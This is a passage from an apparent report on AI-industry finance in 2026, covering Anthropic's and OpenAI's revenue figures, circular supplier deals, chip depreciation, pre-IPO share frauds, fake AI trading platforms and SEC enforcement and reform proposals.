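| Late May 2026 | 47 | 46 |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 68 |

Only the March figures are far apart, and growth explains the difference. Sales rose by 144% in the following quarter, so they must have been much higher in the last four weeks of March than in January. The run rates appear to be honestly calculated, using a lawful formula that makes a growing company look better.

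Profit figures need the same care. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic could truthfully report a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, or an adjusted operating profit of about 10% of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.2 billion of pay in shares. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which Anthropic had issued to an investor and which can turn into shares. The amount Anthropic owed on the notes rose on paper as the company's value rose, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had in practice already agreed to settle them in shares.

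Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter, because the first version of its prospectus gave only a ratio from which readers could work out its sales. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full results to the required standard. Anthropic filed them a week later, and they were weaker. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that sales grew by 47% to $17 billion and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

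### The same dollar, counted twice or once

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI models through cloud companies, but they record the revenue differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI use this way, Anthropic records $1 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own cut, about 20 cents, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*. One of Albergotti's sources estimated in April that recording the full amount, as Anthropic does, would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate.

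The estimate rests on an anonymous source, and the share that cloud companies take varies by contract. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cites another source, who said that net reporting would reduce Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%. On a run rate of $65 billion, that is about $4 billion to $6.5 billion.

Both companies apply the principal-or-agent test that accountants worked out during the dot-com boom. Anthropic considers itself the seller, with the cloud company as its agent. OpenAI considers Microsoft the seller when a customer buys OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and who is responsible to the customer.

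The contracts do seem to differ. When a company gets 20 cents of each dollar, its share looks much like a royalty, while the small part of the price that another company gives up looks like a commission. This does not prove that both companies chose correctly, because the test depends on control rather than on how the money is split, but American accounting rules allow both methods.

### OpenAI's $70 billion

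In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher figure had been an attempt to count partners' sales in full, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

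If the whole $20 billion correction came from sales on which OpenAI gets 20 cents in the dollar, Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models at a rate of $25 billion a year and passing $5 billion of that to OpenAI.

It is still unclear whether anyone was deceived. The Financial Times, as relayed in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, reported that OpenAI was bringing in less than investors had been led to believe, but also that documents shared with its backers put the figure close to $50 billion. Investors who saw both numbers, with an explanation, had no grounds for complaint, but any who saw only the $70 billion and compared it with the sales of a company that reports net revenue would have been misled, even though customers had spent the money.

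Shares in listed AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). People who had bought those shares because of the $70 billion figure were relying on press reports about a different company, and they would find it hard to sue anyone.

OpenAI's later results fit the lower figure. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. A growing company with a run rate of $50 billion in September would have earned about that much over the quarter. The Wall Street Journal found that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly.

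### Suppliers that invest in their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres full of Nvidia's equipment. The companies had signed only a letter of intent. In February 2026 Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a larger OpenAI funding round.

In October 2025 Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages, as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The last target is $600, at which the shares would be worth $96 billion. Accounting rules require a supplier to deduct from its revenue the value of shares it gives a customer, so AMD cannot count the full price of the chips as sales.

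Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, resells its models and owns part of it. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google is also an investor, a supplier and a reseller, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with it.

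To see why critics worry, suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit and owns a stake in the start-up, but its cash falls by $3 billion. If investors value the chipmaker at 30 times its profit, the deal adds $210 billion to its market value. If the start-up then fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and a customer together.

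The short seller Jim Chanos asked why sellers had to keep subsidising buyers if demand for computing was unlimited. He and others compared Nvidia with Lucent, which had lent money to telecoms start-ups. In a memo to analysts in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it did not rely on lending to customers, that its investments were small beside its sales, and that the companies it backed earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. The claim about the size of its investments became weaker after Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI.

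These deals differ from the dot-com era's round-trip deals because the customer wants the chips and uses them. It is harder to tell whether the customer could pay for them without its supplier's money, and the two AI companies look very different in this respect. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the money it had paid Amazon and Google had come mostly from its customers. The critics' case is stronger for OpenAI, which reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and so must be paying suppliers partly with investors' money.

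By the November version of its prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn reports that in June its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. WorldCom got into trouble through similar commitments, leasing lines for traffic that it expected to arrive. Anthropic told investors about the mismatch and the risk that growth would slow, so a buyer who loses money because of it will have taken a risk that the company disclosed.

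Circular ownership also adds gains to suppliers' accounts that don't come from their operations. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on part of its Anthropic stake in the second quarter of 2026, without selling anything, because other investors had paid more for Anthropic's shares. Investors have to subtract such gains to see how Amazon's shops and data centres are doing.

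At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes, which are one part of the stake, at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic recorded the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, because a lender and a borrower measure value from different positions, but found no explanation for the $15.7 billion gap.

Tracing who depends on whom is also laborious. Cape Fear Advisors found eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords, but both sides named each other in their 2026 filings in only four of them. Alphabet, Google's parent, called Anthropic "a private company". Companies usually named Anthropic when the contract was large compared with their own sales, which is roughly the materiality test for disclosure. Investors who are also suppliers do not appear in the related-party section of Anthropic's prospectus, because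 that section covers holders of voting shares and their shares carry no votes.

None of this is fraud. The companies announced the main deals and published the sums. A deal would become fraudulent if, for example, a supplier secretly promised to buy back the chips. An outsider could not see such a promise in these documents.

### How long a chip lasts

A company that buys chips for $90 billion spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. The yearly charge, called depreciation, is $15 billion if the company expects the chips to last six years and $30 billion if it expects three.

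Suppose the chips bring in $45 billion a year, and electricity, staff and buildings cost $20 billion. If the company depreciates the chips over six years, it reports an annual profit of $10 billion. Depreciating them over three years turns that into a $5 billion loss, though the cash flow is the same.

If the company assumes the chips will be useful for six years and they are worthless after three, it will have reported $30 billion in profits by then and must write off the chips' remaining $45 billion book value at once. George Hudson and WorldCom also moved costs into the future, but Hudson deferred the cost of coke that had already been burned, whereas nobody yet knows how long these chips will be useful.

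In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by overestimating how long their chips would last. He thought they would need to replace chips within two or three years because Nvidia releases better ones every year or so, and he called stretching the life of assets one of the more common modern frauds. Nvidia replied that its customers assumed four to six years because the chips lasted that long, and that some sold in 2020 were still heavily used. Chips that are too slow to train the newest models can still be used to answer customers' questions.

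The buyers disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. At the same time Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Companies colluding to inflate their profits would be unlikely to change their assumptions in opposite directions.

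The evidence from 2026 so far favours the longer chip lives. Anthropic said that computing power cost it significantly more on short contracts than under its long-term deals, and Nolan reports that this was the main reason it gave for its third-quarter loss. When computing power is that scarce, owners can rent out old chips at good prices. That could change quickly if the data centres now under construction open just as demand slows.

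How long the chips will last is therefore still disputed, but companies publish the number of years they assume, so investors can redo the calculation with three years. Assuming six years would be fraud only if managers did not believe the chips would last that long. A memo showing that engineers planned to scrap them after three years would be strong evidence of fraud.

### Shares that are not yet on the market

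Most small investors cannot buy shares in a private company such as OpenAI directly. They buy a stake in a fund that says it owns the shares, and sometimes that fund owns only a stake in another fund. The company's share register shows at most the first fund in the chain, so an investor at the end of the chain has to trust every seller in between. OpenAI has warned that it will not recognise transfers made without its consent.

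Linqto, an online platform, offered small investors stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic before they listed. On 2 September 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged two of its former chief executives over an alleged $450 million fraud on thousands of investors between 2020 and 2025, according to *Executives of Linqto, bankrupt pre-IPO trading platform, face fraud charges* (Kelly, 2026). Joseph Endoso pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. William Sarris, the founder, denies the charges, and his lawyer blames customers' difficulties on the company's bankruptcy in July 2025, six months after he stopped running it.

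The indictment alleges that Sarris falsely told customers an algorithm set market prices from supply and demand. He allegedly added markups that sometimes exceeded 200%, even though his lawyers had repeatedly told him this was illegal. At a markup of 200%, a share that cost Linqto $100 sold for $300, so the company's value had to triple before the customer broke even. Like Linqto, United Wireless had set its own price for shares that buyers could not easily sell elsewhere.

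In other cases, the alleged lie was about how investors' money was used. On 30 September the SEC sued Owen Meyer and his firm, Meyer Global Management, which had raised at least $18.5 million from nearly 100 investors, partly for funds meant to hold OpenAI and SpaceX shares. The SEC alleges that Meyer misused at least $1.27 million and spent more than $18,000 of fund money at a strip club in one night (Gerut, 2026, *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*). The case is civil and the allegations are unproved. When SEC staff asked about one transfer, Meyer invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

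The same day, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Christopher Dinelli and Jacob Frankel of Beyond Alpha Ventures with defrauding 35 investors of more than $8.7 million. The firm allegedly listed SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among its holdings, though it had never owned either. It also allegedly raised nearly $6 million for stakes in other private companies but invested less than half of it in them. One couple received a statement showing that their $750,000 had grown to $4.1 million. These charges are also still unproved.

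None of these cases involves wrongdoing by OpenAI, SpaceX or the other companies whose shares were on offer. Those companies' success made the lies easy to believe. The charges came in the months after SpaceX listed in June 2026, and the listing probably contributed to them. When a company lists, people who think they own its shares can see the price and ask for their money, and a fund that never bought any shares has nothing to give them.

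### Fake AI trading platforms

On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued two online platforms that had promised to trade for customers using AI. Customers lost more than $15 million, and the platforms never made a trade, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

The larger one, Cryptoaiml, allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people between August 2024 and March 2025. Romero (2026) describes the scheme in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*. The operators started WhatsApp group chats, where they posed as real professionals, including the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities. They offered trading tips from an AI that was supposedly right 98% of the time, while other members posted about their winnings. Customers who opened accounts saw a dashboard with a growing balance. When they tried to withdraw money, the operators said their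 accounts were frozen and demanded another payment to unlock them.

Customers of the other platform, TSAI Pro, lost more than $2.5 million. It rented out AI "bots" that would supposedly trade on their behalf.

Cryptoaiml also claimed that the SEC had certified it. Within two weeks of setting up the company, its operators sent the SEC a Form D, a short notice that sellers of unregistered securities must file. The form named an executive who apparently does not exist. The website then displayed the filing as proof of approval, much as railway promoters had used provisional registration. By contrast, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the required warning that the SEC has not approved the shares.

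No court has ruled on the allegations, and the lawsuits name no individuals. The SEC traced most of the money to accounts abroad, so victims may recover little even if the agency wins. Neither scheme has much to do with AI apart from the sales pitch.

The alleged frauds in the last two sections total roughly $490 million, nearly all of it at Linqto. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised on a single day that November, but the figure covers only a few exposed cases.

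### Share prices in the autumn of 2026

On 17 November Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later it sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion in the largest flotation on record, according to the Associated Press. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

That was about 50 times Anthropic's sales over the twelve months to September, but only about 22 times its run rate. Priceline's investors faced a similar choice in 1999, when its shares looked cheap or absurdly expensive depending on which revenue figure they used. Anthropic's prospectus gave both figures, and a buyer who thought the latest month's sales would last could reasonably use the run rate.

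Anthropic listed its shares during a bad autumn for other AI stocks. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chipmakers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, slightly below its level after the November drop. Anthropic's shares slipped below their offer price within a week of listing, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it.

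Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about how companies would finance their spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. None of these is an exposed fraud. The closest thing to one was the correction of OpenAI's revenue in October, which moved the whole sector although it changed no company's cash or profit.

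## How regulators are responding to AI claims, and which old remedies fit

The United States has no securities rules specifically about AI, and its agencies apply general laws against deception. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed new regulation of AI and that law enforcement agencies would rein companies in (Rozen and Slattery, 2026, *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*).

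### The SEC's position

In June 2024 the SEC staff who review company filings explained how existing disclosure rules apply to AI, without creating new duties. Their director was Erik Gerding, the law professor who had argued that a boom weakens the rules meant to restrain it. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the staff would consider whether a company described its own AI risks, explained which uses of AI it had started or planned, and had a reasonable basis for what it said about AI's prospects.

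In February 2025 the SEC replaced a larger unit that had concentrated on crypto with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. The new unit's published priorities began with fraud committed using AI. That wording fits a scammer who clones a banker's voice better than a start-up that exaggerates its software, but the SEC has pursued both. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger of Nate. *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) describes this and the parallel criminal case as the first AI-washing cases of the new Trump administration.

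That December the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can recommend rules but not make them, proposed that listed companies say what they mean by "AI", explain how their boards oversee it, and report separately its material effects on internal operations and on customers. Letting each company write its own definition avoids a legal one that would soon go out of date. But one company's "AI" may be another's ordinary software, so investors could judge each claim but not easily compare them. The SEC has not turned the proposal into a rule.

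David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, told Reuters on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, as investors worried about circular deals. He said he wanted "accurate disclosures about material information" but named no company (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

### Cases and penalties

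The SEC is bringing far fewer cases than it did two years ago. The figures below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and are for fiscal years ending 30 September.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $7.2 billion ($1.3 billion adjusted) | $343 million |
| Returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |
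| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |

The number of actions is a better guide to SEC enforcement than the money won, because one case can dominate a year's total. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) reports that $14.9 billion of the $17.9 billion in penalties and repayments the SEC won in fiscal 2025 came from the Stanford Ponzi scheme, an old case. The SEC brought 456 actions that year, the fewest in at least 20 years, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026).

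The SEC gave its reasons in a statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It said that the previous leadership had rushed out cases before the presidential inauguration and pursued novel legal theories, and that the new leadership was concentrating on fraud cases, which can take two years or more. It also complained that the previous leadership had brought 95 record-keeping cases since 2022.

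Some of this is fair, since a case about missing text messages does little for anyone who bought shares in a fake AI company. But actions fell by 235 between 2024 and 2026, and even if all 95 record-keeping cases had come in 2024, dropping them would explain only about 40% of the fall. The point about delay is easier to test, because any fraud cases the SEC has been building since 2025 should start to appear in the 2027 figures.

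The SEC (2026) does not say how many of its cases concern AI. The penalties in the known AI cases are small. Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000.

Shareholders have been more active than regulators. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities lawsuits, counted 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Not all AI lawsuits are about exaggeration. Reddit's shareholders, for example, sued in June 2025 over what the company had told them about the effect of Google's AI search summaries on its traffic.

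Christie and Manningham (2026), in *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation*, describe two cases in which judges let shareholders sue over a company's claims about its technology. Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, had said its pricing algorithm could adjust quickly to a changing market. Upstart, a lending platform, had said its AI had a "significant advantage" over ordinary credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to the economy. The rulings show that a boast can stop being puffery once it compares the AI with something measurable. They don't show that the companies lied, because at this early stage a court assumes that the shareholders' account is true.

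### Looser rules

In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an order that had barred Rytr from offering its AI tool for writing customer reviews. The agency's new leadership decided that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation. The agency has kept its orders against sellers, such as Workado, that misstated what their AI could do.

The SEC's proposals of May 2026 go much further. According to Dunshee (2026), writing for the law firm Cooley, companies could choose to report twice a year instead of quarterly. Companies whose publicly tradable shares are worth less than $2 billion would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that companies had complained about most. The present limit is much lower for most purposes. Newly public companies would be exempt for at least five years regardless of size. If the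 SEC adopted that rule as drafted, Anthropic would not need such an opinion until late 2031 at the earliest.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins says he wants to "make IPOs great again". The United States had more than 8,000 listed companies in 1996 and about half as many in 2024, and private companies tell the public very little. If lighter rules persuaded a company like Theranos to list ten years earlier, investors would learn more about it, even from thinner reports. That is a good argument for lighter rules, but the SEC is also making it easier to invest in private companies, which gives them less reason to list.

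Some investors' groups object to half-yearly reports. The CFA Institute and others warn that these would widen the gap between those who have information and those who don't (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Most investors in one survey also opposed the proposal (Sagalow, 2026, *62% of investors oppose SEC proposal to reduce public company quarterly reports*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed could publish less, including about their risks. Congress meant lighter rules to help young companies temporarily, but they would become the norm.

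These were still proposals in the autumn, but one change took effect in May. Since 1972 the SEC had settled only with defendants who agreed not to deny the charges publicly. It dropped that condition, partly because defendants may then settle sooner, which would get money to victims faster. An AI company can now pay a penalty and still tell its customers that it did nothing wrong.

### Other countries

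Few governments have measures aimed specifically at AI washing. South Korea has probably come closest. In 2025 its Fair Trade Commission and consumer agency searched online shops and found 20 suspect advertisements, nearly all for products such as fans and dehumidifiers that were advertised as having AI but used ordinary sensors. Sellers corrected or removed the advertisements, and the commission planned guidelines on when a product can be marketed as AI.

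Chinese stock exchanges question listed companies that attach themselves to a fashionable technology, and can censure them. Britain has no special rule for AI claims, but since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine companies that mislead consumers up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, without first going to court. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system, which might help a judge decide whether a product is one. But its fines for misleading information apply only to what companies tell officials and official testers, so customers and investors have to rely on older laws.

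### Reasonable grounds before the claim

Britain's Directors Liability Act 1890 made directors show they had reasonable grounds for what they printed in a prospectus. The FTC has applied a similar rule to American advertisers since 1972, when it held that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The SEC can sue people who were merely careless in selling securities, under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Private investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which requires more than carelessness.

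The rule suits claims about what an AI product does now, because software can keep a record of every job. A company that says its AI completes 93% of orders should have a log from which it calculated that figure, and without one it had no grounds for the claim.

It is less useful for broad claims about ability. Suppose a company says its model reasons as well as a junior lawyer and cites an exam score. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the score supports the claim, and the model may have changed since the exam.

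The cost of testing a claim depends on how bold the claim is. Pieces Technologies would have needed doctors to check about 300,000 summaries to support its claim about severe errors. To claim fewer than 1 severe error per 1,000 summaries, it would have needed to check only about 3,000, which would take a doctor 250 hours. Critics can reasonably object that testing is expensive and that the rule would mostly silence small companies, but a start-up that cannot afford the smaller test can still say that it hasn't measured its error rate.

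### Forecasts and strict liability

Strict liability makes a speaker pay for a false statement even if the speaker was honest and careful. American law holds companies to nearly this standard for statements in their own prospectuses. If courts treated forecasts the same way, companies might stop making them. An AI company may honestly expect its next model to do a job it turns out to be unable to do, and juries judge such expectations with hindsight.

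A law Congress passed in 1995 protects forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and product plans, in shareholder lawsuits if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The law also protects a forward-looking statement if shareholders cannot prove the speaker actually knew it was false. Recklessness is usually enough for fraud, but not for these statements.

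Suppose the fruit-sorting company is listed on a stock exchange and says, "Next year our machine will sort 2,000 apples an hour." It warns that the camera still misses bruises on green apples and that fixing this may take longer. The law protects that forecast even if the machine never gets past 900. It would not protect the claim "Our machine sorts 2,000 apples an hour", because that describes the present. A warning that the camera "may" have trouble with green apples would not help much if the engineers already knew it did.

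The protection doesn't cover private companies, initial public offerings or audited accounts, and it doesn't apply when the SEC or prosecutors bring the case, so Saniger could not have used it. Its most questionable feature is that many courts treat the two conditions as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings is protected even if its managers knew the forecast was false.

Some evidence suggests that the protection encourages forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that they published more forecasts after the 1995 law, with no sign that the forecasts became less accurate. The internet boom was beginning at the same time, which gave these companies other reasons to make forecasts. But companies seldom publish forecasts in initial public offerings, where the protection does not apply, so the fear that they would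 stay silent without it seems justified.

The SEC's Rule 175 offers a sensible compromise. Since 1979, it has protected forecasts in documents filed with the SEC unless they lacked a reasonable basis or the company made them in bad faith. The same standard would protect an AI company whose forecast turned out wrong, provided it had done some work to support the forecast. Strict liability could then apply to statements about what the product does today, which a company can check.

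In February 2026, Atkins suggested protecting companies further by shielding them from lawsuits for failing to report how highly publicised events had affected their business (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). If the SEC's definition of such an event covered the rise of AI chatbots, a suit like the one against Reddit would become harder to bring.

### Published and audited figures

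Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence that audited figures still work. It largely settled months of argument about whether the company's run rates were real. Auditors also know how to catch invented customers and sales, the main allegations against Joonko and AllHere.

But many of the figures that matter most for an AI company are outside the accounts. Under SEC guidance from 2020, listed companies should define measures such as run-rate revenue and explain how they calculate them, but auditors don't have to test them. An auditor could do so cheaply and without knowing anything about AI. If software completed 93% of Nate's orders, the chance that five orders picked at random had all needed a person would be less than two in a million. An auditor who traced five random orders and found a worker in the Philippines behind each one would have had enough evidence to reject the 93% figure.

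More frequent figures also help when a business changes quickly. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. With half-yearly reports, shareholders might not have seen the loss until early 2027, and only combined with fourth-quarter results. Companies could still publish quarterly results voluntarily, and most British companies kept doing so after Britain stopped requiring them in 2014.

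The SEC defends easing the rules for smaller companies on grounds of cost. These companies make up about 80% of listed companies but only 6.5% of the market's value, so most invested money would stay under the full rules. But a company's size may not show how much checking it needs. Carol Simon's study of the 1933 Act suggested that disclosure rules helped most among obscure companies, where buyers had no good gatekeepers.

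### Independent testers

The US standards agency, NIST, has tested face-recognition software for years. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the results by name. Anyone who doubted IntelliVision's claim to be among the most accurate could check it against those results. The same kind of testing would work for other narrow tasks with right answers, such as detecting AI-written text or finding weapons in school bags.

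General-purpose models are harder to test this way. No single test covers everything people use them for, and published questions can end up in a model's training data. The tester also needs the version that customers will get, which was the difficulty with both Llama 4 and o3. Testers also cannot tell from a product's answers whether a model or a person produced them. Someone who tested Nate by buying trainers would have received the right ones even if a person had placed the order.

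Independent testers may also not stay independent. If developers choose and pay them, a tester who gives low marks will lose business, and developers can use a tester's approval as advertising. A levy on all developers could fund the testing instead, with someone other than the developers assigning the testers. Developers would object, with some reason, to giving outsiders early access to valuable models, so this remedy would probably have to start with products already on sale.

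### Rules that reach private offerings

Private companies usually have no duty to publish their accounts before a fraud comes to light. A 1964 law extended regular reporting to unlisted companies only if they had enough shareholders.

A disclosure threshold based on money raised would suit AI start-ups better than one based on the number of shareholders, which would miss many of them because a few funds can supply hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that had raised $500 million, for instance, could be required to publish its audited sales once a year without revealing anything about its technology. That rule would have covered Theranos but not Nate, which raised less.

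The case against requiring audited accounts from private companies is that professional investors can ask for them themselves, and if they choose not to, the loss is mostly theirs. Dyck's study of start-ups found allegations of fraud at fewer than 1% of the larger ones. But this argument weakens as more of the public invests in private companies, which the SEC now proposes to allow.

Individuals currently need a net worth of more than $1 million or an income above $200,000 to qualify as accredited investors. On 30 September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on letting people qualify by passing an exam instead. *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter, 2026) describes a two-hour exam with about 75 multiple-choice questions, which would cost about $100 to take. A pass would last ten years. The SEC (2026) said demand for private investments was growing and that it wanted to widen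 access while protecting people from fraud.

Testing investors' knowledge is surely fairer than testing their wealth, but it gives them little protection against a lie. JPMorgan Chase would have passed an exam on the risks of buying a start-up, yet it was still deceived into buying Frank. The other proposals would let more fund managers charge fees based on investment gains. For private assets that rarely trade, those gains often depend on the managers' own estimates. SEC staff had published a statement on such valuations two days earlier.

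### Enforcement during the boom

Tracy Wang advised looking for fraud while a boom is still going on, but the SEC now has fewer people to do that. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years. Woodcock says he is building a focused programme and that the number of cases is a poor measure of it. The agency has formed a working group on fraud against small investors and an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI). According to WilmerHale, the office should help staff spot anomalies and review documents faster.

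AI may well help investigators read documents, but it is less likely to replace them in a case like Nate's, where the evidence was in a call centre abroad and the defendant, Saniger, lived in Spain. The government brought charges almost three years after a news site first raised doubts about Nate. Three months after the charges, the SEC had still not managed to serve Saniger with its complaint, as Leiva and colleagues noted.

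Employees, short sellers and journalists have each exposed more fraud than the SEC has, but they need someone to act on what they find. Some of them are also leaving the field. Hindenburg Research, the short seller that exposed Nikola, announced in January 2025 that it was closing.

Employees are the most promising source of tips about fraud at AI companies, because they know whether the software works. Since 2010 the SEC has been able to pay them 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only if the penalties and repayments in the case exceed $1 million. An employee who reported Delphia's false claims about machine learning would have received no award, because Delphia paid only $225,000.
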